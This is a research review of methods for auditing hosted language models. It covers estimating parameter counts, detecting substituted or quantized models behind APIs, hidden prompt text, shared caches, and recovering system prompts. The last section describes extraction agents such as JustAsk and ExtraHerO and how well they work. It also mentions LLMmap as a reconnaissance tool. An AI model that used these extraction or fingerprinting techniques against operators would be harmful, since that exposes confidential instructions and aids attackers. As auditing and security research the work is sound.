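A company can also raise its model's score by training it on more text about the subjects in the test. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) examined how well models recall scholarly references. In 16 models from four families, recall followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the model's size and the topic's share of the training data. These two factors together explained about 60% of the variation. Better coverage of a topic can therefore make up for fewer parameters, and someone who sees only the answers can't tell how much of a score comes from each.

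Li's own results support this. Among 345 computer scientists, citations and a related measure of academic impact explained only about 35% of the variation in how often models recognised them. Models recognised those credited with widely used software much more often, probably because tutorials and blog posts repeat their names. Models of the same size could therefore get different scores if their developers filter such pages differently.

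### The next word in *Alice in Wonderland*

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by testing models on texts that almost every company's training data should contain. Each model gets 4 to 24 words from a work such as *Hamlet* or the US Constitution and has to predict the next word.

The test uses 37 famous texts, six lengths of excerpt, 100 random positions for each and five ways of phrasing the request. Four obscure texts provide a baseline for how well the model predicts words it hasn't memorised. This takes 123,000 prompts per model and produces 444 measurements. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, combines them into the single weighted sum z that best separates the models from one another. The fitted curve is

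N = 41.18 · e^(0.62z)

with N again in billions of parameters.

Nikolić fitted the curve to 19 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. All were dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. Size and index were closely correlated (R² = 0.95). When Nikolić left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. Halving the estimate therefore gives a plausible lower bound.

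A direct comparison gives another bound. If a hidden model does significantly better across the texts than a dense model of known size, Nikolić concludes that the hidden model is larger. Among the dense models, about 91% of such conclusions were correct. Nikolić publishes the higher of the two bounds, which can be wrong because it is partly statistical.

The assumption about training data has been only partly tested. Nikolić shows that models largely agree on which famous texts are easiest to continue, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts. But if every famous text appeared twice as often in one company's data as in another's, the first company's models could score higher without any change in the order. A company could also train its model not to recite books, which would make the model look smaller than it is.

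The method also requires reasoning to be off, since a model that reasons first might do better than it could from memory alone. This excludes several of the strongest current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, because developers can't turn reasoning off for these models.

### Total and active parameters

Mixture-of-experts models have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the smaller number active for each token. Across 41 open models of this type, Li found that total size explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active size explained 41%. This suggests that these models store facts across all their experts, so Li's estimates refer to total size.

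Sturb and LawrenceC think this comparison exaggerates the difference. Most of the models have 10 to 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range makes any correlation look weaker. In the April data, the typical error was a factor of 1.69 for estimates based on active parameters and 1.49 for those based on total parameters. Most people in the field assume that the leading closed models are mixtures of experts. Calibrating on open models of that type alone would raise the highest estimates by about 18%, which is small compared with the width of the bands.

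Nikolić is more cautious and claims only lower bounds for these models. On 16 open models, the bounds were between 11% and 86% of the listed size, but one of the listed sizes may be too high. Nikolić lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22, and bounds it at 151 billion. Li's table gives 141 billion for Mixtral 8x22B, the model from which Microsoft built WizardLM-2. If the two models are the same size, the bound is too high.

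### Where the two methods disagree

Nikolić applied the test to 21 closed models, most of which also appear in Li's full results. The table compares seven of them:

| Closed model | Li's 90% band | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 240 billion to 2.5 trillion | 405 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 to 157 billion | 405 billion |
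| GPT-5.3 | 330 billion to 3.4 trillion | 217 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 156 billion to 1.6 trillion | 12 billion |

The bands for Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini follow from their scores and Li's equation, since he doesn't print them.

Sonnet 4 is the only direct contradiction in the table, and it supports Li's explanation that refusals lower the scores. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 have similar estimates on famous texts, 572 and 563 billion parameters before halving, but about 49 and 760 billion on Li's questions. A cautious model has less reason to refuse a request to continue *Hamlet* than a question about an obscure researcher.

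The results for OpenAI's models are harder to reconcile. Before halving, Nikolić's estimate for GPT-4.1 mini is 21 billion parameters, while Li's equation gives about 500 billion. A mixture-of-experts design probably wouldn't explain the gap, because Nikolić's estimates for open models of that type never fell below about a fifth of the listed size. OpenAI's models may recite books less readily, or they may have been trained on more of the facts in Li's test.

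The direct comparison gives a hidden model a lower bound equal to the size of the largest dense model it beats. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all get a bound of 111 billion parameters, the size of Cohere's Command A, because each beats that model but no larger one. Nikolić suggests, based on this shared bound, that OpenAI has kept its models under a "strict parameter ceiling", but a lower bound can't show a maximum size. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro also gets 111 billion, and Nikolić lists it at a trillion. The largest dense models in the comparison have 405 billion parameters, so the method can't give a higher bound than that.

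### Estimates from price and speed

Before these studies, analysts usually estimated a model's size from its price and speed, because a larger model needs more hardware to produce each token. In December 2024, the research group Epoch AI guessed in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had around 400 billion parameters. It assumed that Anthropic charged well above its costs, and noted that the model stayed fast even with 100,000 tokens of context. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, compared with a reported 1.8 trillion for GPT-4.

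For GPT-4o, Li's equation gives 390 billion parameters, with a range of about 120 billion to 1.2 trillion, and Nikolić's bound is 111 billion. All three results are compatible with each other, but they are also compatible with almost any size in that range.

Prices can mislead about model size because companies choose them for many reasons. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* lists GPT-5.5 Pro at six times the price of GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 Pro scores less than one point higher on Li's questions. Li attributes the difference between the two models to longer computation for each answer, not to more stored facts. Epoch AI also cautions in *Long context latency scaling GPT vs Claude*, a 2026 comparison of response times, that prices needn't reflect the cost of running a model.

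GPT-5.5's price and what it remembers both suggest that it is larger than GPT-5.4. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* describes GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first new scale-up in pre-training, the main stage of training, since GPT-4.5, and notes that it costs twice as much as GPT-5.4. Li's central estimates are 1.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.4 and 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. OpenAI didn't disclose the parameter count when it released GPT-5.5, so the SemiAnalysis report supports an increase in size but not either of Li's numbers.

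Two models allow a limited check of Li's equation against listed sizes. Li's table gives no parameter count for MiMo V2 Pro or DeepSeek V3.1, but Nikolić lists them at 1 trillion and 670 billion. The equation gives about 300 billion for MiMo V2 Pro, with a band that ends just short of the listed size, and about 150 billion for DeepSeek V3.1, with a band that ends at 490 billion.

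## Audits of live services: which model is running, and how

A customer who pays for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, gets text with no proof of which model wrote it. The company running the service could save money by substituting a cheaper model, storing the weights in fewer bits (quantization) or turning reasoning off. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) pointed out in *Model Equality Testing* that neither users nor regulators had a rigorous way to check. They built one, and others have followed. All of these checks rely on outputs leaking information about the model, the same kind of leak that helps competitors and attackers.

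### Forty one-word answers

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models by the answers they tend to repeat. When asked to name a smell, for example, many language models answer "lavender". A model that answers "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, will usually give that answer again.

Parikh asked 94 models 96 questions of this kind, eight times each, and counted the answers. The method attributes a new set of answers to the model most likely to have given them. Parikh adds 0.1 to every count, so an answer that a model has never given counts heavily against it without ruling it out. If one model answered "petrichor" five times out of eight and another never did, a single "petrichor" favours the first model by 5.1 to 0.1, or 51 to 1. Multiplying such ratios across questions soon separates most models.

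The method picked the exact model 54.5% of the time with one answer to each of ten questions, 92.5% with 40 questions, and 98.4% with all 96. Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. In a blind test on a second hosting company, DeepInfra, it identified all ten models, although ten is a small sample and some of the reference answers may have come from DeepInfra too. A short system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

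The method always picks one of the models it has profiles for, so it would misidentify an unknown model as the known model with the most similar answers.

In October 2026, Parikh applied the method to 96 endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter. The endpoints claimed to serve 13 open-weight models, and the whole audit cost $7.20. Of the 96, 92 came out as the model they claimed to be. The other four did not:

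| Claimed model | Closest match | Rank of the claimed model among 94 | Parikh's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | A different model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | Probably reasoning turned off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | Unresolved |

The Kimi endpoint answered without reasoning, while other providers' copies of Kimi K2.5 reasoned on every call. When Parikh turned reasoning off at those providers, the three that could be scored also looked like the older Kimi K2. The DeepSeek endpoint's closest match changed to Grok 4.5 on a later day, so the name in the second column does not indicate which model was running there. The Mistral endpoint is Mistral's own, and may serve a newer release under the old name or the right release with added text.

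Another 18 endpoints were identified as the claimed model but gave measurably different answers from other providers' copies of it, so a match doesn't mean that two providers serve a model identically.

### The endpoint that billed like Gemma

In addition to the one-word answers in the Maverick case, the endpoint identified itself as Gemma 4, made by Google DeepMind, in two of three tries when asked for its name. These replies alone would be weak evidence, because models often misidentify themselves. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), which presents an earlier identification method, lists a version of Microsoft's Phi-3 that identified itself as GPT-4 and a version of Google's Gemma that identified itself as GPT-3.

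The billed token counts are harder to explain away. Model families split text into tokens differently, so the length of a message in tokens depends on the model. This endpoint billed three test messages as 20, 43 and 24 input tokens. Providers of Gemma 4 billed the same counts, while Maverick uses 15, 40 and 21. A hidden prompt of fixed length added to Maverick would not explain the differences of 5, 3 and 3, because it would add the same number of tokens to each message.

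Parikh reported the finding to the provider and to OpenRouter on 14 October. The provider replied that the endpoint served Meta's official release of Maverick in an 8-bit format, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records the next day. By 20 October it no longer listed the endpoint.

Three kinds of evidence point to a substitution, and the provider's reply explains none of them. But nobody outside the provider has inspected the machine, so the substitution is unconfirmed, unlike the hidden dimensions that OpenAI confirmed. The apparent substitution also affected ordinary customers. On the day of the audit, four of ten requests for Maverick that named no provider came back with Gemma's token counts.

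### Text the customer never sent

Token counts can also show that somebody has added text before the customer's message. Parikh sent the question "What is today's date?" to many models through OpenRouter, without a system prompt. GPT-4o's bill listed 12 input tokens, and Grok 4.7's listed 1,247. Different tokenizers can't account for a gap that large. Grok's count exceeded GPT-4o's by 1,235 tokens on every message. From the second call on, 1,152 of Grok's input tokens came from a cache, so the added text was the same each time. The count isn't enough to determine what the text contains, or whether xAI or OpenRouter added it.

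Some other models had smaller surpluses. The same question was billed as 243 tokens on Palmyra X5, a model from the company Writer, and as 181 on MiniMax M3. Of the 95 audited endpoints that could be compared with other providers of the same model, 19 charged for more input than usual, and 15 of those 19 were still identified as the claimed model.

A service may add text to a prompt without billing for it. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3 all gave the correct date, although their bills listed only 11 or 12 tokens. A model's weights can't contain the current date, so these models must have received it in some way that the bill leaves out. Billed tokens therefore give only a lower limit on the added text.

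### Earlier tests and their false alarms

LLMmap sends a few chosen questions and passes the answers to a trained classifier. It told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy, with as few as eight queries, across different system prompts and sampling settings.

Gao and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether an endpoint's answers come from the same distribution as those of the published weights. Their test samples completions from each source and counts how often two completions have the same character in the same position. The endpoint fails if completions from different sources agree less often than completions from the same source, by more than chance would explain.

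"Model Equality Testing" reports audits, run in summer 2024, of 31 endpoints that served four Llama models at nine companies. At 11 endpoints, the outputs differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from them about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would alter the answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that Together learned of the results only on publication.

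A failed test shows a difference, which can have an innocent cause. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to five models without changing the weights. Gao and colleagues' test then wrongly rejected the model 67% of the time, and a newer test based on the ranks of answers did so 53% of the time. Wang, Zhao and colleagues instead test the model's actions. They offer it several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and record which one it picks. These preferences changed less under an added prompt, and this test wrongly rejected the model 7% of the time.

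Tests can also miss real changes. Gao and colleagues' test detected quantization, watermarking and similar changes with a median success rate of 77.4%, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time. The rate was usually close to 5%, the rate expected by chance.

Substitution is even harder to detect when only some of the answers come from a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this routing dilution, and notes that most methods give only a yes-or-no result and can't predict how many queries an auditor will need to detect a given level of dilution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for these substitutions by calculating how improbable each answer is under the claimed model. An honest provider's choice of temperature or system prompt tends to shift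 all the answers together, so the method first adjusts for a shared shift and then counts the answers that are still unusually improbable.

The method's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 real endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. They then simulated a provider that replaces one answer in ten. With 200 requests, the method caught the main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and settings. The two older tests, recalibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, caught no substitutes in the settings where the researchers could compare them.

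However, with default settings and answers of up to 400 tokens, it caught an older Qwen model 69% of the time when one company hosted the model, but never when it ran on the developer's own platform. It also needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't check whether a seller is serving GPT or Claude.

### Resellers of closed models

For closed models, an auditor can use the developer's own API as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. The study found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models on three of the services.

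Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed identification with LLMmap. At two services, the answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a controlled test with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of cases where the model was the one claimed, so about one false alarm is expected among 24 endpoints.

Not all 11 look like fraud for profit. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini matched the larger GPT-4o, one sold as GPT-5 mini matched GPT-5, and two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reseller has little reason to make such a swap, and the controlled test had only three honest endpoints, so the real error rate may be higher than the test showed. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that a match supports an identification but does not prove it.

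A service can also pass an identification test and still perform much worse than the official API. The test correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.82% on Google's API. The researchers could not establish why.

These gaps affect safety research as well as customers. On one set of harmful requests combined with a published jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a safety study that used a reseller would have underestimated the risk.

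### Number formats read from 20 logprobs

An endpoint can serve the right model in a less precise number format that is cheaper to run. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) showed that logprobs can reveal the format of the logits. The two main formats in its results are FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, and BF16, which uses 16. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, compared with about 0.0000001 for FP32.

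Each logprob is its logit minus a shared number, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. For example, a format that can store only multiples of 0.25 might give three tokens logits of 3, 2.25 and 0.75. Subtracting the shared number, 3.456, gives logprobs of −0.456, −1.206 and −2.706. None of these is a multiple of 0.25, but adding 3.456 to all three makes them multiples again. If the logits had been stored more finely, almost certainly no single number would do this for 20 tokens at once.

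BF16 has only 65,536 storable values. A program can try each of them as the first token's logit, work out the shift that this implies, and check whether the other 19 logits then also land on storable values. The full write-up, *precision extraction*, reports these results from 100 prompts per model:

| Format of the logits | Models | Prompts that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | 100% |
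| BF16 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| BF16 | GPT-4.1 nano | 98% |
| BF16 | GPT-4o | 97% |

The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 ones. The program reports BF16 only if 20 numbers fit a coarse grid, but it reports FP32 whenever no coarser format fits. If a provider stored the logits in BF16 and then rescaled them in FP32, the program would still report FP32. The researchers checked the method by rounding the logits of a small open model, but no provider has confirmed the results. The results apply only to the logits, since a model can use other formats in its earlier layers.

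A small amount of random noise in the logprobs would defeat the test, and the researchers don't expect it to work on newer models, most of which return no logprobs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* proposes a cheap way to detect unannounced updates by requesting a single token at regular intervals and testing whether the average logprob of each candidate token has changed. This method also needs logprobs, so it will work on fewer models if providers keep withholding them.

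### Who shares a cache

Many requests begin with the same text, so providers often save the intermediate results of processing that text and reuse them. This practice, called prompt caching, speeds up replies. If all customers share one cache, a fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared response times for new random prompts with those for prompts whose opening had just been sent, from the same account or another one. Without caching, the two sets of times should follow the same distribution. The researchers checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. To detect caching, they required a result that chance would produce less than once in 100 million tries.

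Tests in September and October 2024 detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of the eight shared a cache across all customers for at least one model. For Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the tests found sharing only within an organisation, as Anthropic and OpenAI documented. The tests missed DeepSeek's cache, which DeepSeek reported in its API responses, so a negative result doesn't prove that a provider has no cache.

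The researchers could not reconstruct other people's prompts in practice, because that would require detecting one extra cached token at a time. They told the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes.

The audit also showed that text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, must be decoder-only if it is a transformer. OpenAI had not disclosed this. The model replied faster when a prompt shared its first 95% with an earlier one but ended differently. The output changed with the ending, so OpenAI wasn't returning a stored answer. In a decoder-only transformer, each token takes account only of the tokens before it, so saved results for the opening can be reused with a new ending. In an encoder, every token takes account of the whole text, so a new ending would make the saved results useless.

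A gateway can undo a provider's fix for cache sharing between customers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts when customers connected directly. Sharing appeared at all three when customers connected through OpenRouter, because OpenRouter sent their requests from its own account and the provider treated them as one organisation. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys.

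The evidence is uneven. Groq reported cached text throughout the tests between OpenRouter customers, and the timing evidence from Fireworks was clear. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests hit the cache, far below Fahey's 50% threshold for detection, though random prompts of 4,096 tokens should never match by accident. Fahey also writes that the 2025 audit showed token-by-token reconstruction to be feasible, but Gu and colleagues reported failing to do it.

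### Shared mistakes as a sign of ancestry

A buyer may also want to know whether a new model is a retrained version of an old one, or whether the vendor built it on someone else's model. Li looked for signs of this in models' answers to the obscure questions he used to estimate their sizes. Two unrelated models may both give the correct year a museum opened, but if both are wrong, they will rarely give the same wrong year.

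Li calculates how often two models give the same wrong answer to the questions they both get wrong. For models from different companies, the median share is zero. Li treats a share of at least 0.30, together with a large overlap in correct answers, as a sign that the models have the same underlying weights. A share between 0.10 and 0.30 suggests a common ancestor, and a lower share suggests separate training.

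GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro score 0.56, which suggests that they share the same weights. Consecutive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 all score below 0.10, which suggests that OpenAI retrained the model each time. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 score 0.23. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer on eight of nine questions, which is consistent with Anthropic's public description of 4.1 as an update made after the main training.

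The samples are small, with between 7 and 71 shared failures per pair. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 never gave the same wrong answer, but they had only 15 failures in common. Two models with a true match rate of 0.10 would show no matches in 15 questions about one time in five, so the result doesn't rule out a common ancestor.

With about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies, some high scores are bound to occur by chance. GPT-5 and Grok-4 score 0.38 on 21 questions, which Li considers too few to rule out an innocent explanation. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scores between 0.36 and 0.50 against GPT-4o, a Llama model, a Mistral model and a Qwen model. These four can't all be its parent, and Li suspects Baidu trained it on text from several models. A shared mistake can therefore come from shared training text as well as from shared weights.

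Parikh's comparison of one-word answers produced a similar lead. The company Writer hasn't named a base model for Palmyra X5, but Palmyra's answers are closest to those of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and Qwen's are closest to Palmyra's. Parikh notes that this shows only that the two models answer alike.

### What auditors and attackers each gain

Pasquini and colleagues present LLMmap as a tool for reconnaissance, the first stage of a security test or an attack. Attackers who know which open-weight model an application uses can download a copy and search it for weaknesses without the operator noticing or limiting their attempts. The researchers tested only applications under their own control. They released the tool, arguing that it would help defenders more than attackers.

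Whether an audit helps customers or attackers depends on what the operator has already said about the model. OpenRouter lists its endpoints by model name, so an attacker learns nothing new from an audit that confirms the name, and an audit that contradicts it protects the customer. If a chatbot's operator doesn't name the model, there is no claim to check. Identifying the model is then mostly useful to attackers and competitors, though it also helps buyers who want to know what they are paying for.

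Customers and honest providers both benefit from separate caches for each user, which remove the privacy leak. The same timing test can confirm that the fix works. The choice is harder with logprobs, because withholding them protects a few technical details but also removes the cheapest check on silent changes, along with the ellipse and ranking signatures that could tie an answer to particular weights.

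Providers can't withhold the answers themselves, so tests based on text will remain possible. But a dishonest provider could recognise published test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Parikh suggests keeping some questions secret and changing them regularly, but hasn't tested whether this works.

Auditors could also check which model is running without relying on leaks. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* proposes running models on secure hardware that can certify which software it is running. A provider could also attach a cryptographic proof to each answer, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition network. Both approaches need the provider's cooperation, which a provider that secretly substitutes models has no reason to offer.

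## System prompts: what has been recovered and how it can be checked

Billed token counts can show that hidden text comes before a customer's message, but not what the text is. Researchers and hobbyists have tried to recover the text, but their results are hard to check because usually only the operator has the original.

A model can disclose its system prompt because the prompt is ordinary text in its context. The network receives the operator's instructions and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, with markers between the parts, so it can repeat the instructions as well as follow them. Training can make a model less likely to repeat them, but the text stays in the context.

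An outsider can recover a system prompt in two ways. One is to question the model about its instructions until it writes them out, word for word or in paraphrase. The other is to use a separate program that infers the instructions from the model's probabilities or from its answers to ordinary questions.

### Inferring a prompt from its effects

Each word of a prompt slightly changes the model's probabilities for the next token. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao et al., 2023) measured how far this effect reaches by replacing one word in each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and comparing the probabilities before and after. When the replaced word was far back in the text, the probabilities of the most likely tokens hardly changed, but those of unlikely tokens still did. A full list of probabilities therefore contains information about distant words.

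They then trained a small language model to turn such a list back into the prompt, using training data from a collection of 2.33 million instructions. The target was Llama-2 7B, an open-weight model, so they could compare each reconstruction with the original. The method recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly, and 23% for the chat version of the model. On two collections of prompts unlike the training data, the rate fell to between 6% and 11%.

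These prompts were at most 64 tokens long, while many captured commercial prompts run to thousands of words. The method also needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, far more than current APIs return.

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) introduced output2prompt, a method that removed the need for probabilities. It asks ordinary questions, joins the answers together and passes them to a model trained to infer the prompt. No single question looks suspicious, so an input filter has little to detect. Zhang et al. tested the method on several kinds of prompt, including those of real apps from OpenAI's GPT Store. The reconstructions were close in meaning to the original prompts, even when the wording differed.

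Output2prompt did much worse on prompts of 100 to more than 4,000 tokens. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that its reconstructions contained on average 0.3% of the original's key terms, such as tool names and constraints. But they used only four questions per prompt, and the method is meant to combine many answers.

Ordinary answers may be more useful for recognising a known prompt than for reconstructing an unknown one. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) proposes that the owner of a prompt record a signature from the product's answers. The owner could then test whether a suspected copy's answers are closer to that signature than to an unrelated baseline, without having to read the copy's prompt.

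### Forty-one models and one threshold

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried the more direct approach of getting models to state their instructions. They built a software agent, JustAsk, that chooses among 28 fixed strategies and favours those that have worked on the model in question. In January 2026 they ran it through OpenRouter on 41 models, of which 12 were closed, 23 had open weights and 6 were community variants. They report success on all 41.

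For most of these models, JustAsk had no original prompt to compare with, so it defined success as consistency among several descriptions of the instructions, some collected with the same strategy and some with different ones. An embedding model turns each description into a list of 3,072 numbers. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the texts are, and identical texts score 1. The consistency score averages the similarity within a strategy and the similarity between strategies, and a score of at least 0.7 counts as success.

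Zheng and colleagues chose 0.7 after looking at the distribution of scores. The lowest-scoring model reached 0.715, so the perfect success rate depends on where they drew the line:

| Required consistency | Models that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 41 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 37 | 90.2% |
| 0.80 | 30 | 73.2% |
| 0.85 | 19 | 46.3% |

Their own grading of the recovered texts is more modest. Only one model, Grok (2%), produced its prompt word for word. Another 29% gave detailed rules and priorities, and 68% gave a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful and avoiding harm.

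The records behind the scores are also unclear. In a note to the full results, Zheng and colleagues write that they recorded consistency within a strategy for 2 models and consistency between strategies for 32, but the results list both scores for all 41 models.

### Why consistent answers can be wrong

If a model invents new instructions each time, its answers will disagree and the score will be low. But a model can also score high by inventing the same instructions every time, or by describing behavior it learned in training. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures agreement, not accuracy.

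A high similarity score may mean little, as an example from Zheng and colleagues shows. An unnamed model says twice that it is an AI assistant made by a certain company, that it aims to be helpful, safe and honest, and that it declines harmful requests. The two descriptions have a similarity of 0.891, which Zheng and colleagues count as a successful extraction with high confidence.

A model can write such a description without any system prompt. Anthropic's published system prompts apply to its apps, not its API. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison reports that in May 2025 he asked Claude Opus 4 through the API which model it was. It replied that it was Claude, created by Anthropic and "built to be helpful, harmless, and honest".

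Zheng and colleagues also reached the 41 models through an API, where the developer normally writes the system prompt. If the developer sends none, there may be nothing to extract, but some providers add hidden text, as the token counts for Grok suggest. In August 2025, Willison (2025) discussed an undocumented prompt in OpenAI's API for GPT-5, which seemed to take precedence over developers' own instructions. An API call sent without a system prompt may therefore carry hidden instructions or none, and a consistency score doesn't show which.

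Eleven of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of them never named the right one. A company is unlikely to put a rival's name in its own system prompt, so these models probably learned the name from training text generated by other companies' models. All 11 still count as successful extractions, including StepFun's Step3, which named three different developers in different attempts and scored 0.770.

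The same doubt applies to Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the whole industry has adopted the same principles. They base it on their finding that 96% of the recovered texts mention avoiding harm and 91% mention being helpful. If many of the texts are self-descriptions, these figures may instead reflect what models learn to write about themselves.

### Comparisons with known prompts

The evidence is much stronger for the few products whose prompts the researchers could obtain in another way. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which hands some tasks to subagents with prompts of their own. JustAsk recovered 6,973 tokens of instructions from the main agent and four subagents. Anthropic distributes Claude Code as a software package, and a company called Piebald AI had decompiled it, which means turning the program back into readable text. Zheng and colleagues used the result to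 check the prompt of one subagent, Explore:

| Product | Source of the known prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Explore subagent | Decompiled package | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Published by xAI | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool | Open source code | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool | Open source code | 0.67 |

The Explore prompt contains specific rules, including a ban on creating, changing or deleting files and a four-step procedure that the researchers also found in a related subagent's prompt. A model is unlikely to produce such details from general training. JustAsk can therefore recover the substance of real instructions, at least from some products.

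Zheng and colleagues also argue that consistency is a good proxy for accuracy. In tests with known prompts, the two rose together as a conversation went on, with a correlation of 0.94. But all of these tests had a prompt to find, so the correlation doesn't show what happens when a model has no system prompt.

### Long prompts and hidden steps

Li and colleagues argue that earlier studies made extraction too easy by using short prompts and showing the attacker the model's full output. To test harder cases, they gave GPT-4o 150 prompts at five levels of complexity:

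| Level | Approximate length in tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | A role for the model to play |
| 2 | 250 | A role, plus an output format or tools |
| 3 | 500 | A role, format, tools and multi-step logic |
| 4 | 600 | The same, plus defences against extraction |
| 5 | Over 4,000 | Prompts from real products |

The researchers knew the exact text of every prompt, so they could measure accuracy directly. An existing extraction method did gradually worse with each level on all five measures. Length alone may not explain the decline, because level 4 adds defences and level 5 uses text from a different source.

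In another test, the model wrote out its reasoning, tool use and final answer, and a script then deleted everything except the answer. Recovery got worse again. Many current products hide intermediate steps in the same way, so methods that work on a simple chatbot may not work on them.

Agents show even less, because a user may see only clicks and typed text. Li and colleagues tested six agents that operate a phone, a web browser or a PC. Older methods recovered none of the prompt's key terms in 24 of the 30 pairings of method and agent. Their own method, ExtraHerO, which reconstructs a prompt section by section, recovered between 4% and 77% of those terms. On the chatbot prompts it averaged 31%, compared with 20% for the best older method.

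### When the opposite instruction scores higher

These percentages count key terms because the usual measures of similarity can fail badly. Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. They compare it with two possible recoveries, one that tells the agent to refuse all three tasks and another that correctly describes the original task in different words.

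| Measure, out of 100 | Opposite meaning | Faithful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 59.11 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L | 84.00 | 27.27 |
| METEOR | 93.79 | 25.30 |
| BERTScore | 96.72 | 86.53 |

The first three measures mainly count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words. The reversed instruction repeats almost all of the original and adds "refuse" three times, so it scores best on every measure.

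Counting key terms doesn't solve this problem, because an instruction that forbids reading the calendar still contains the word "calendar". A safer check is to run the same model with the original and recovered prompts and compare what it does. Li and colleagues also ran this test. Agents using prompts recovered by the older methods often produced text similar to the original agents', but their actions rarely matched. Only ExtraHerO's prompts reproduced a substantial share of the actions.

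The agent tests also show that a similarity score based on embeddings can be high even when few or no key terms have been recovered. On an agent called MobileAgent, one older method reached a similarity of 74% without recovering a single key term. On SeeAct, a web agent, ExtraHerO reached 78% with 4% of the key terms. The two studies calculate similarity separately, so 74% here may not equal 0.74 in JustAsk, but these results are still a good reason to doubt that a score of 0.7 means much.

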